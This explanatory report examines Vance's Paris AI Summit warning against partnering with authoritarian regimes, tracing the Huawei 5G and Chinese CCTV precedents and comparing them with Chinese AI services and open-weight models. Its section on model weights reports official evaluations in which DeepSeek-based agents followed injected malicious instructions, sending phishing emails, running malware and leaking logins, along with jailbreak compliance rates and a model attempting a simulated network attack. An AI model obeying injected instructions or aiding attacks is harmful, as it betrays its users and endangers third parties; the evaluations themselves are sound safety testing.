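# JD Vance's Paris AI Summit Warning and the Chinese 5G and CCTV Precedents

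## What did Vance say in Paris, and how was it understood?

On 11 February 2025 JD Vance, the vice president of the United States, addressed government leaders and technology executives at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He spoke for about fifteen minutes, mostly against regulating artificial intelligence too tightly. He spent less than a minute advising other governments not to partner with authoritarian regimes. As precedent, he cited countries that had bought cheap surveillance cameras and mobile-network equipment from such regimes, and said some of them had learned the consequences. Vance named no country or company in this passage, the Paris warning, but reporters took it to be about China.

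CCTV stands for closed-circuit television, though most of the cameras at issue now connect to the internet. 5G equipment is the antennas, switches and software that operators use to build fifth-generation mobile networks. Chinese companies sell both worldwide. The best known, Huawei, makes network equipment. The US government had spent years urging its allies to treat Huawei as a high-risk vendor, meaning a supplier that a government restricts because a foreign state could compel or influence it, so an audience of ministers in 2025 hardly needed to hear the company's name.

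### The summit, DeepSeek and the declaration

President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India hosted the summit on 10 and 11 February. It followed the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023 and a second meeting in Seoul in May 2024. The new name, AI Action Summit, marked a change of purpose. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Macron wanted to convey optimism about adopting AI and investing in it, whereas the earlier meetings had focused on risk. He also wanted a larger gathering, and the French brought in more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, compared with the British cap of 100 people from 30 countries.

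The trip was Vance's first abroad since he took office in January, according to CBS News' *Vance to attend global AI summit in Paris*. China sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier in charge of industrial policy. He came as President Xi Jinping's special representative, according to Dang's *Chinese Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to attend Paris AI summit*.

Three weeks earlier, on 20 January, the small Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The release set off what the economist Acemoglu (2025) described as a massive drop in the share price of Nvidia, the American chipmaker. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, put the fall at 17%. Investors had assumed that good AI required enormous spending on chips, but DeepSeek reported strong results on a relatively low budget. Ordinary users cared more that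 its app was free. In the weeks after the release, the app became the most downloaded in 140 markets, including Brazil and India, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025).

People could use R1 by running the model themselves or through DeepSeek's app. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and run it on their own computers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) explains that weights are the numbers that hold what a model has learned in training. A ministry could run R1 in its own data centre without sending DeepSeek anything. The app is a hosted service, so everything a civil servant types into it on a work phone goes to DeepSeek, which runs the model on its own machines. By the time of the summit, a growing number of countries had blocked the app on government devices over security concerns, according to The Standard's *Vance puts Europe, China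 on notice over AI regulation*.

The summit also produced a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that committed its signatories to little. It called for AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy, wider access to the technology in poorer countries, and more international coordination. The text that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published lists 60 signatories, including the European Union and the African Union Commission, while CSIS counted 61. China signed the declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

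Britain and the United States had different reasons for refusing to sign the declaration. A spokesman for the British prime minister said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. He added, as quoted in PBS's *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit*, "This is not about the U.S." The American reasons were reported second-hand. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a repost of the Financial Times news report, cites an official from a signatory country who said that the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, relays a report in the Times that Washington had set three conditions: no mention of existential risk, of AI's environmental impact or of the United Nations. The final text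 does not mention existential risk, but it refers twice to the UN General Assembly and makes sustainability one of its priorities, so if the Times was right, it met only one of the three conditions.

The declaration does not address whose equipment or models a government should buy. Dozens of governments signed it alongside China on the day Vance warned them about authoritarian partners, but it would be a mistake to treat their signatures as a reply to him.

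### Where the warning stands in the speech

Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) gives the full transcript of the speech. Vance began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He then made four points. First, he said American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States the "partner of choice" for foreign countries and businesses. Second, he warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Third, he said AI had to stay free of ideological bias and American AI would never serve as a tool of authoritarian censorship. Fourth, he said the administration would ensure that AI created jobs for American workers.

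Early on he also said that the United States had every component of "the full AI stack", meaning the layers an AI system needs: chips, data centres, models, and applications. A country can buy all of these from one supplier or from several, and Vance did not say which layers his warning against "partnering" covered.

Vance came to the warning through the third of his four points. He had been complaining about American image generators that drew George Washington as black, then turned to "hostile foreign adversaries" who, he said, had used AI software to rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech. He said some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence and capture foreign data. He said his administration would stop them, guard American AI and chips against theft, and work with allies to "close pathways to adversaries" seeking dangerous capabilities.

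Vance's warning is four sentences long, about 120 words, and starts a little after the eleven-minute mark. He told his "international friends" that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long-term". He said everyone knew the "cheap tech in the marketplace", from CCTV to 5G equipment, that these regimes had subsidised and exported. But he said he knew, and thought some people in the room had "learned from experience", that such a partnership meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that sought to "infiltrate, dig in and seize your information infrastructure". He closed with the Silicon Valley adage that "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product."

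Vance's promise to close pathways concerns the technology that adversaries can get from America and its allies, while his warning concerns the technology those allies get from adversaries. He linked the two only with the words "such regimes". A government might easily accept the promise and doubt the warning, since stopping the theft of chip designs has no bearing on whether a Brazilian hospital should use a Chinese chatbot.

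### The steps of the argument

Taken apart, the passage makes four claims, and each could be true or false independently of the others.

Vance began by saying that the equipment was cheap and that the exporting state had "heavily subsidized" it. He did not quite say that the subsidy explains the low price, but the passage needs that reading, because the subsidy is what makes the price suspicious. A company may also sell cheaply because it produces on a huge scale or accepts thin margins. A subsidy is evidence about the seller's motives, but it does not by itself show that a camera leaks data, and an expensive camera can leak data too.

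The passage's main claim is about what the supplier's state does next, and Vance's verbs cover at least three different harms. To infiltrate a network is to get secret access to it. To dig in is to become hard to remove, which the image of the chain also suggests. This is usually called lock-in, when changing supplier has become very costly or slow for the buyer. To seize infrastructure is to control it, for example by switching it off in a crisis. One of these harms can occur without the others. A country might find it very expensive to replace antennas that never spied on anybody. The "master" in Vance's sentence is a state, but the seller is normally a company, so something has to link the two, such as a law that obliges companies to help the intelligence services. Vance said only that the master "seeks" to do these things, not that any regime had succeeded.

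Vance then said that some people in the room had learned all this from experience. This may not count as evidence, because he named no country, contract or incident and left the audience to supply its own examples. An argument from precedent depends on what happened in the earlier case, so this claim most needs checking, yet he gave it the least support. Read literally, his "never" is wrong if even one country bought the equipment and did well out of it. A fairer reading is that such purchases tend to cost more in the end than they save at the start.

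Vance left the last claim, that AI deals will go the same way, unspoken. None of the four sentences contains the word "AI", but the setting and the sentences just before them make the subject clear, and nobody seems to have misunderstood him. Because the comparison was implicit, he never had to say how an AI model is like a camera or an antenna. The likeness is easy to see for a hosted service, where the buyer stays connected to the supplier, but less obvious for weights that a buyer has downloaded. Sharma, writing nineteen months later, draws the same parallel with Huawei but attributes the dependence to Chinese firms giving the weights away and then selling the rest of the stack around them.

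The adage is an odd choice because it does not fit the precedents. People usually say it of free websites, which make money by selling their users' attention and data to advertisers, whereas governments and operators paid for their cameras and antennas, even if they paid less than the full cost. The adage does fit a free chatbot, so the most likely target is DeepSeek, whose app had spread around the world in the preceding weeks. This is an interpretation, since Vance mentioned neither the company nor its product. He introduced the adage with the words "Should a deal seem too good to be true", which could equally describe a cut-price offer to a government building a network or a data centre. If he did mean DeepSeek, the adage suits the app much better than the model's weights, because the app's users hand over their data and someone who runs the model privately need not.

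### How reporters and commentators read it

Coverage of the speech generally agreed that the warning was aimed at China. The Financial Times report that Unique Tokens reposted called it a "thinly veiled jab against China". Hallam, writing for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, put it under a heading about a veiled China warning, and CSIS described Vance as "hinting at China". CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris* pointed out that he had mentioned neither China nor DeepSeek, then presented the line on CCTV and 5G as extending to America's allies the threat he had made against adversaries. The version of the story in The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, was the most explicit, explaining that Vance meant surveillance cameras and 5G equipment "widely sold abroad by China". Zhang Guoqing was in the audience, according to London Business School's *Deconstructing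 JD Vance's speech on AI* (2025).

Hallam went further and applied Vance's argument to DeepSeek, a reasonable inference but Hallam's own. The article puts a paragraph about DeepSeek's free model and Nvidia's fall between Vance's sentence on cheap exports and his sentence on the authoritarian master, then describes Vance as warning against "these cheap options". In the speech, the two sentences are consecutive, and the cheap options are cameras and network equipment.

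Most of the coverage focused on topics other than the warning. The Financial Times gave it one sentence and spent the rest of its report on regulation, the declaration and who would set the terms for AI. Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the paper that the speech was a complete reversal of the Biden administration's approach. Frederike Kaltheuner of the AI Now Institute said that after DeepSeek's success, Europeans had briefly thought that they too could compete. "Vance just dumped water all over that," McBride said, and paraphrased the message to Europe as "you're actually not the ones who are making the calls here".

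McBride's remark changes how the warning sounds, although he was not talking about Chinese suppliers. If Europe is not to make AI on its own terms, it will be a buyer. In his first point Vance told buyers whom to choose, and in the warning he told them whom to avoid. Together they amount to a sales pitch, which does not make the warning false but gives listeners a reason to ask for evidence. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke directly after Vance, who had already left, and offered an alternative, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe.

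Vance's admirers gave the warning different amounts of emphasis. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised the speech as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, gave China more weight and counted the Chinese Communist Party as one of the speech's three audiences, with the European Union and Big Tech. WORLD's *An America First agenda for AI?* treated Vance's promise that American AI would remain the gold standard, rather than the warning, as an answer to DeepSeek.

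John Mullins, in the London Business School commentary, thought that Vance had left out competition. He argued that if DeepSeek could appear so suddenly, Chinese leadership in AI might be close. A few months later, the Carnegie Endowment made the related point that cheaper, "good enough" Chinese systems may become the default in poorer countries, regardless of who builds the most powerful model. The warning matters most to these buyers because they have the most to save by ignoring it. They would want to know how earlier customers had fared, but the Financial Times, Deutsche Welle and CBS News reported the warning without examining any country that had bought Chinese 5G or CCTV equipment.

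## What happened to countries that bought Chinese 5G equipment and cameras?

Several countries that bought Huawei equipment have since paid to remove it, which supports the Paris warning about cost. The evidence for the warning about spying is weaker, because most of what has been published concerns flaws that a spy could have used. Britain examined Huawei's code for a decade without catching the company in any wrongdoing, and banned it after American sanctions. The claim about subsidies is accurate, although the usual figure is probably too high.

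### State money

In December 2019 the Wall Street Journal estimated that Huawei had received as much as $75 billion in support from the Chinese state. The total included about $46 billion in loans, credit lines and other support from state lenders, up to $25 billion in tax savings between 2008 and 2018, and smaller sums in grants and land discounts. Huawei replied that its grants were small and immaterial, and that other technology companies in China could claim the same tax breaks.

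The actual subsidy must be well below $75 billion, because that total includes loans and credit lines. A state bank expects Huawei or its customers to repay a loan, so the subsidy is only what they save by borrowing below the market rate, and some credit lines go unused. Huawei's point about tax breaks is a weaker defence than it looks, because a tax break for a whole industry still makes that industry's exports cheaper. For a poorer buyer, the financing may matter more than the price. An operator that can borrow from a Chinese state bank to buy Chinese antennas may never get a comparable loan for Swedish ones.

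State subsidies are a trade concern as well as a security concern, and trade law can address them separately. When the European Union launched its 5G security plan in January 2020, it also raised the possibility of anti-dumping duties and other penalties for companies that benefit from such subsidies (Fortune, 2020).

Hikvision, the largest maker of surveillance cameras, has a more direct tie to the state. Its controlling shareholder is China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence electronics company, and state entities hold about two-fifths of the shares. Its accounts list government subsidies and tax refunds as income. Hikvision says it operates independently. State ownership gives Beijing a say in the company's strategy but does not prove that Hikvision sold any camera below cost.

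### Vulnerability and proven spying

A company that sells a mobile network stays connected to it for years. Its engineers log in remotely to find faults, and it sends software updates that the operator installs without being able to read every line. An intruder could get in by either route. The supplier could also tell an intelligence service about a flaw in its product before telling its customers. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft cybersecurity law, treats it as a warning sign if a country requires companies to report such flaws to the authorities early. China has had such a rule since 2021.

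Vance left out the legal link between Chinese companies and the state, which is Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. It requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Huawei has circulated a legal opinion from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun that no Chinese law lets the authorities order a manufacturer to install back doors. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2019 that he would refuse such a request, but it is doubtful that he could, because companies in China have no independent court to turn to. The law is good evidence that Beijing could demand help, but not that it has done so.

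The most detailed public evidence comes from Banbury, Oxfordshire, where Huawei opened a Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in 2010 so that security-cleared staff could test its products on behalf of the British authorities. An oversight board under the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reported on the work each year. In 2019 the board described serious defects in how Huawei wrote software. One base-station product contained 70 full copies of a common encryption library, in four different versions. Careless code lets in any competent attacker, Chinese or not, and would also make a deliberate back door harder to detect. The board could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term, but said the NCSC did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over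 five years on better engineering.

In April 2021 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant revealed a confidential report that the consultancy Capgemini had written for the operator KPN in 2010. Capgemini had concluded that Huawei staff, including some in China, could listen in on any KPN mobile number and see which numbers the Dutch police and intelligence services were tapping. KPN said it had never found that Huawei had taken customer data, and Huawei denied any wrongdoing. Nobody has shown that anyone misused this access, though a supplier with that much access might have been able to hide the evidence.

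Bloomberg reported in December 2021 that a Huawei software update installed on an Australian operator's network in 2012 had contained code that copied traffic, sent it to China and then deleted itself. Bloomberg relied on former officials who had received intelligence briefings, and Huawei rejected the story. If true, this is the clearest case of spies using a supplier's access. In January 2018 Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China had paid for and built, had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. Chinese officials called the story absurd, and African Union leaders publicly denied it. Huawei had supplied equipment for the building, but nobody has shown that the data left through that equipment.

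No government has published technical proof that Beijing spied through Huawei equipment. Intelligence agencies have good reasons to keep such proof secret, so the lack of published proof is weaker evidence against the accusation than it would be in most disputes. Still, a minister in Nairobi or Brasília who cannot see the secret evidence is being asked to take it on trust.

### Why Britain changed its mind

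In January 2020 British ministers decided to allow Huawei a limited role in 5G networks. They would keep high-risk vendors out of the core, which controls the network and directs traffic. In the access network, which connects phones and other devices, such vendors could supply up to 35% by 2023. According to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, its security experts were then satisfied that they could manage the risk, but had warned that further sanctions might change their assessment.

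On 15 May, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the United States imposed sanctions that cut Huawei off from products built on American semiconductor technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to reorganise its supply chain around replacements that the agency had too little confidence in. The inspectors at Banbury knew the products they had been criticising, but now they faced equipment with unfamiliar parts. On 14 July the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and ordered them to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

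The government did not cite any newly discovered spying in its explanation. Politics may have played a part, since Conservative backbenchers had rebelled over Huawei in March and Washington had lobbied against the company for years. But the change between January and July was in American policy. Britain suffered because its main ally had decided to cripple its supplier, which is a real drawback of buying from Huawei but not one that Vance listed.

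The government was less strict about full-fibre broadband. It expected to give operators up to two years to stop buying from Huawei, because it did not want them to depend on a single remaining supplier.

Johnston (2020) put the cost of the reversal at up to £2 billion and the delay to 5G at up to three years. Telecoms Tech News (2020) gave a delay of only one year. The two estimates cover different restrictions. Oliver Dowden, the digital secretary, attributed one year of delay to the ban on new purchases and two to three years to all the restrictions on Huawei together, including January's cap. Ed Brewster, a spokesperson for Huawei UK, said the ban threatened to move Britain "into the digital slow lane" and push up bills.

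BT, one of the largest operators, described a more manageable cost. After the January decision, it told investors to expect about £100 million a year for five years, or 2.4% of its annual capital spending, according to Strand Consult, a Danish telecoms consultancy that argues for removing Chinese vendors. BT planned to cover much of that by bringing forward investment it would have made anyway.

### How operators get locked in

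Early 5G relies on existing 4G equipment, and the two work together most easily when they come from the same company. An operator that wants a new 5G supplier may therefore have to replace its 4G equipment too. In February 2020, Vodafone told investors that it would remove Huawei equipment from the core of its European networks within five years, at a cost of about €200 million. It said it could not justify removing modern 4G networks as well, and would have to delay 5G in any country that forced it to do so.

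Strand Consult regards this as lobbying and points to Denmark. Two of the three nationwide networks there, with about 62% of subscribers, had relied entirely on high-risk vendors. Both switched vendors during their normal upgrade, without delaying 5G. In June 2026 the measurement company Opensignal ranked Denmark first among 29 European countries for network performance. The Danish case suggests that lock-in is weakest just before a planned upgrade and strongest just after one. It also explains why a long deadline like Britain's costs less than a short one.

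The United States took a faster and more expensive approach with its small operators. In 2020 Congress provided $1.9 billion for the "rip and replace" programme, which reimburses them for removing equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer. Approved costs came to nearly $5 billion, so many operators had only part of the funding for their projects until December 2024, when Congress let the regulator borrow about $3 billion more. Strand Consult notes that the programme covered small rural operators and no nationwide network, so its costs are not a reliable indication of what a large European operator would pay.

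Germany offered its operators no such money and asked less of them. In July 2024, Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica agreed with the government to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026. They have until the end of 2029 to replace the Chinese software that manages the rest of the network, but they can keep the antennas. Strand Consult estimates that about 46,000 German mobile sites, or 58% of the total, still use Huawei 5G equipment.

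### The European Union's binding rule

The EU's 5G toolbox of January 2020 was a set of recommendations that included restrictions on high-risk suppliers. By June 2023 only ten member states had imposed restrictions and three more were preparing laws, according to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The European Commission then declared that excluding Huawei and ZTE was justified. Cullen International's *National frameworks for high risk suppliers in Europe* (2026) found that by March 2026 every member state had national rules except Bulgaria, Greece, Hungary and Croatia, which had proposed some.

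National rules do not necessarily remove much equipment. Austria has such rules, but Strand Consult estimates that its exposure to high-risk vendors was 70% at the start of 2026, compared with about 30% for Europe as a whole. Europe's figure was about 45% a few years earlier. Suppliers not considered high-risk already provide more than 95% of network cores, so the dispute is now mostly about antennas and the equipment that runs them.

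On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed to make removal compulsory by revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The Commission could designate a country as a cybersecurity concern after considering its laws, courts and record of hacking. Companies established in that country, or controlled from it, could then count as high-risk. Once a list of high-risk suppliers was published, mobile operators would have at most 36 months to phase out those suppliers' components, and the Commission would set the timetable for fixed and satellite networks later, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The proposal named no country, but China's foreign ministry said that it lacked a factual basis and politicised cybersecurity, according to MLex's *China pushes back on EU plan to phase out 'high-risk' ICT suppliers* (2026). In May the Commission again recommended that governments keep Huawei and ZTE out of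 their connectivity infrastructure, as reported in The Next Web's *Brussels reissues its Huawei warning, six years on*.

The proposal cannot become law until both the governments and the European Parliament agree to it. El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026) reported in September that Parliament was cutting the deadline to two years, while Spain wanted four. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reported that the governments had suggested a more flexible limit that would depend on the security risk and the available alternatives.

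In late November the governments abandoned the plan to designate whole countries. They feared economic retaliation from Beijing, according to a Politico report cited in Kitson (2026), *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*. The Dutch government had objected in June that the criteria were unclear and that the legal and geopolitical consequences could be far-reaching. The EU would keep the power to ban or remove individual companies' equipment, and Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) judged that Huawei remained exposed. But regulators would have to make a case against each company, whereas the original text let them start from its home country. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the retreat as a loss of geopolitical influence.

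Strand Consult expects the regulation to take effect in 2028. With a 36-month limit, some Huawei antennas could lawfully remain in use until 2031, eleven years after the toolbox.

### The disputed bill

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) estimates that the phase-out would cost mobile operators €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year for three years, about €10 billion to €13 billion in total. Seventeen telecoms chief executives warned in September that it could cost up to €40 billion, according to Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026).

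Much of the gap comes from differences in scope. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, estimates €16 billion to €22 billion for mobile networks, up to €5 billion for fixed networks and €9 billion to €12 billion for the transport networks that link them. The upper ends total €39 billion, and the executives probably reached their figure in roughly this way. For mobile networks alone, the industry's estimate is less than double the Commission's.

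The rest of the disagreement is largely about whether to count equipment that operators would soon have replaced anyway. Strand Consult expects the cost to be lower than the Commission's estimate because operators will have replaced so much Chinese equipment before the law applies. It puts the cost of removing Huawei's 5G antennas and related equipment in Germany at €2.5 billion, about €29 per person, and calls this a one-off investment. That would still be a substantial expense for Deutsche Telekom, whose share would be €1.1 billion. Strand Consult says the company spends about €300 million a year on that part of its German network, so its share would equal nearly four years of spending.

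Groups with an interest in trade with China have sponsored higher estimates. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU and the accountancy firm KPMG put the cost of excluding Chinese suppliers at up to €367.8 billion over five years, according to MLex's *Excluding Chinese suppliers under Cybersecurity Act risks costs to EU, says report* (2026). That figure covers several sectors, including energy, and is not an estimate of the cost of replacing 5G equipment. A study for the Netherlands China Business Council estimated that Dutch businesses would lose €290 million to €2.2 billion in the first year, according to *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

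### Hikvision and Dahua cameras

Cameras are easier to replace than mobile networks, and researchers have documented serious flaws in them. In 2017 researchers found ways around the login on many cameras from Hikvision and its main Chinese rival, Dahua. In September 2021 a researcher using the name Watchful IP disclosed a fault that let anyone who could reach an affected Hikvision camera over a network take full control of it without a password. Hikvision issued a fix, but owners had to install it, and a year later security researchers still found tens of thousands of vulnerable cameras online. Watchful IP did not think the Chinese government had ordered the 2021 fault as a back door, arguing that nobody would build one that way.

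An intruder who controls a camera can see who enters a ministry and may be able to reach other computers on the same network. Citing an internal memo, Reuters reported in December 2020 that suspected Chinese hackers had copied footage from security cameras at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa. The hackers used compromised servers in the building, so another brand of camera might not have stopped them.

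The United States acted first, with a 2018 defence law that barred federal agencies from buying Hikvision and Dahua cameras from August 2019 and, a year later, from contracting with companies that used them. In October 2019 the US government also restricted exports to both companies over their role in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. That objection was to how China used the cameras at home and has no bearing on whether they leak data abroad. In November 2022 the communications regulator stopped approving new models from either company unless the company could show that it would keep them out of government buildings, critical infrastructure and other security uses.

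That same month Dowden, by then a Cabinet Office minister, told British departments to stop equipping sensitive sites with cameras from companies subject to the National Intelligence Law, to disconnect existing ones from core computer networks, and to consider removing them early. Hikvision said it was "categorically false" to call the company a threat to national security and that it could not send its customers' footage to third parties. Cameras create less lock-in than antennas, probably because a department can disconnect a camera from the internet and keep using it until a replacement arrives, whereas an antenna cut off from the network is useless.

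In Australia, much of the work was finding the cameras. James Paterson, an opposition senator, questioned government departments for about six months and announced in February 2023 that they had more than 900 Hikvision and Dahua devices. The defence minister, Richard Marles, promised to remove those at defence sites. The European Commission's January 2026 proposal lists surveillance equipment among the supply chains where dependence on high-risk suppliers may be dangerous, but its 36-month limit applies only to mobile networks.

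## Does the comparison hold for Chinese AI?

The comparison holds for a hosted Chinese AI service, which gives its supplier more access than an antenna does. It mostly fails for an open-weight model that a buyer runs on its own servers, because the supplier can't see or change the model after the download. The remaining risk is that training has left hidden flaws or political bias in the weights.

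### Four purchases by one city

A city might buy Chinese street cameras and a Chinese private 5G network for its trams and emergency services. It might also pay for a hosted Chinese AI service that helps staff draft letters and summarise files, and download a Chinese open-weight model to do the same work on its own servers.

| | 5G network | Camera system | Hosted AI service | Open-weight model on the city's servers |
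|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the data? | The city, and the supplier's engineers when they log in to find faults | The city, anyone who exploits a flaw, and the supplier if footage passes through its cloud | The city and the supplier, which receives every question and file | The city alone, unless software connected to the model sends data out |
| Who can change the product after sale? | The supplier, through updates that the city installs | The supplier, through updates that the city installs | The supplier, at any time | The city alone |
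| What does switching cost? | Years of work and new equipment, least at a planned upgrade | New cameras, which the city can buy gradually | Probably weeks or months of testing and moving records | Probably weeks or months of testing, but the servers stay |
| What can the supplier cut off? | Updates, spare parts and repairs | Updates and cloud features | The whole service | Future versions only |
| Can it carry hidden flaws or political bias? | Hidden flaws | Hidden flaws, and bias in software that classifies people | Both, in the model and in the filters around it | Both, in the weights, though the city can test and retrain them |

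A hosted chatbot can expose more data to its supplier than mobile network equipment does. Apps already encrypt much of the traffic that crosses a mobile network, so an eavesdropper at the antenna learns less than the word "infiltrate" suggests. To summarise a letter, a hosted chatbot has to process the readable text on the supplier's computers.

Using a Chinese model hosted by an American company falls between the last two columns. Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1 from their own data centres within two weeks of its release. A city that used R1 this way would send its files to Microsoft or Amazon and nothing to DeepSeek.

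### What the hosted service sends to China

Three data protection authorities found fault with DeepSeek's app in the first half of 2025. Italy's authority asked the company what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

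In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February after the Personal Information Protection Commission raised concerns. The commission reported in April that the app had sent users' prompts and device information to an affiliate of the Chinese company ByteDance without the users' consent. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, and downloads resumed that month. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. She said DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data had protection in China equivalent to the EU's.

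None of the three authorities showed that Chinese officials had read anyone's conversations. But the dispute over Huawei was about whether data could leave the network unnoticed, whereas DeepSeek's privacy policy said that it stored users' data in China. Since the National Intelligence Law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, Beijing could ask DeepSeek for the data and would not need a back door. A draft cyberbullying law of July 2026 would add to companies' duties to the state by requiring network service providers to monitor AI content and cooperate with the government, according to Conventus Law.

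Carelessness is a risk too, as it was with Huawei's code. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a DeepSeek database that included chat histories.

Within two weeks of R1's release, Taiwan barred its public bodies from using DeepSeek. On 4 February 2025 Australia ordered federal departments to remove DeepSeek's products from government devices, and several South Korean ministries blocked the app the same week. The Czech government banned it throughout the public administration in July. The Czech cyber agency's warning exempted open models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers, a distinction Vance did not make in his speech.

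These bans are also evidence that Chinese AI creates less lock-in than 5G equipment. Britain gave its operators more than seven years to remove Huawei from 5G, while Australian departments could delete the DeepSeek app almost at once. The comparison somewhat understates the lock-in AI can create, because hardly any department had built anything on DeepSeek by February 2025. A city that had spent three years connecting a hosted assistant to its tax and housing records would find it harder to stop using it.

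It would also have to accept changes it did not ask for. In July 2026 two of China's most popular AI apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, switched off features that let users create their own AI characters and agents, ahead of new Chinese rules on humanlike AI. Qwen's users lost access to their earlier conversations with these agents, and Doubao told its users that they could not retrieve theirs after 15 October, according to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). The rules exclude workplace assistants, so a city's letter-writing tool would probably have survived. Still, users of a hosted service lost working features because of regulation in Beijing, and they could do nothing about it.

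### What training can leave in the weights

The best argument against Vance's comparison is that downloaded weights don't send data anywhere by themselves, but this covers only the model. A city will connect the model to other software, and may want to use it as an agent that reads email, opens documents and fills in forms. Somebody could trick an agent with email access into sending data out.

The most detailed official test of this risk comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert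 them from their task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. This is a serious reason for a city to be careful about what it lets such an agent do. But any attacker could exploit the weakness, which gives Beijing no privileged access and resembles the defects that British inspectors found in Huawei's software.

CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which means phrasing a request so that a model ignores its safety rules. When CAISI used a common technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. But weak safeguards are not unique to Chinese models. When the American network company Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on R1 in January 2025, all of them worked, as did 96% on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta.

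CAISI is not neutral. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The gaps it measured are too large to dismiss for that reason, but DeepSeek has since replaced the models it tested. In April 2026 CAISI tested a newer one, V4 Pro, and found it to be the most capable Chinese model it had assessed by then, about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. That delay is acceptable for a city that wants help with letters.

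In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This is a danger to anyone a user decides to attack, but it has little bearing on whether the model's buyer becomes dependent on China.

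The biggest difference between AI and an antenna is that AI can be politically biased. Carnegie Endowment (2023) traced the origins of China's main rules on algorithms and AI and showed that they were written largely to control information. Developers train their models to comply. In CAISI's 2025 test, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In a study published in early 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from both countries. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36% of the time, while OpenAI's and Meta's models each refused less than 3% of the time.

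A foreign city would notice this bias more in some languages than in others. When CAISI questioned Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, in Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, compared with only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The bias would hardly affect a parking permit, but it could matter a good deal in a school or public library, especially for residents who speak Chinese.

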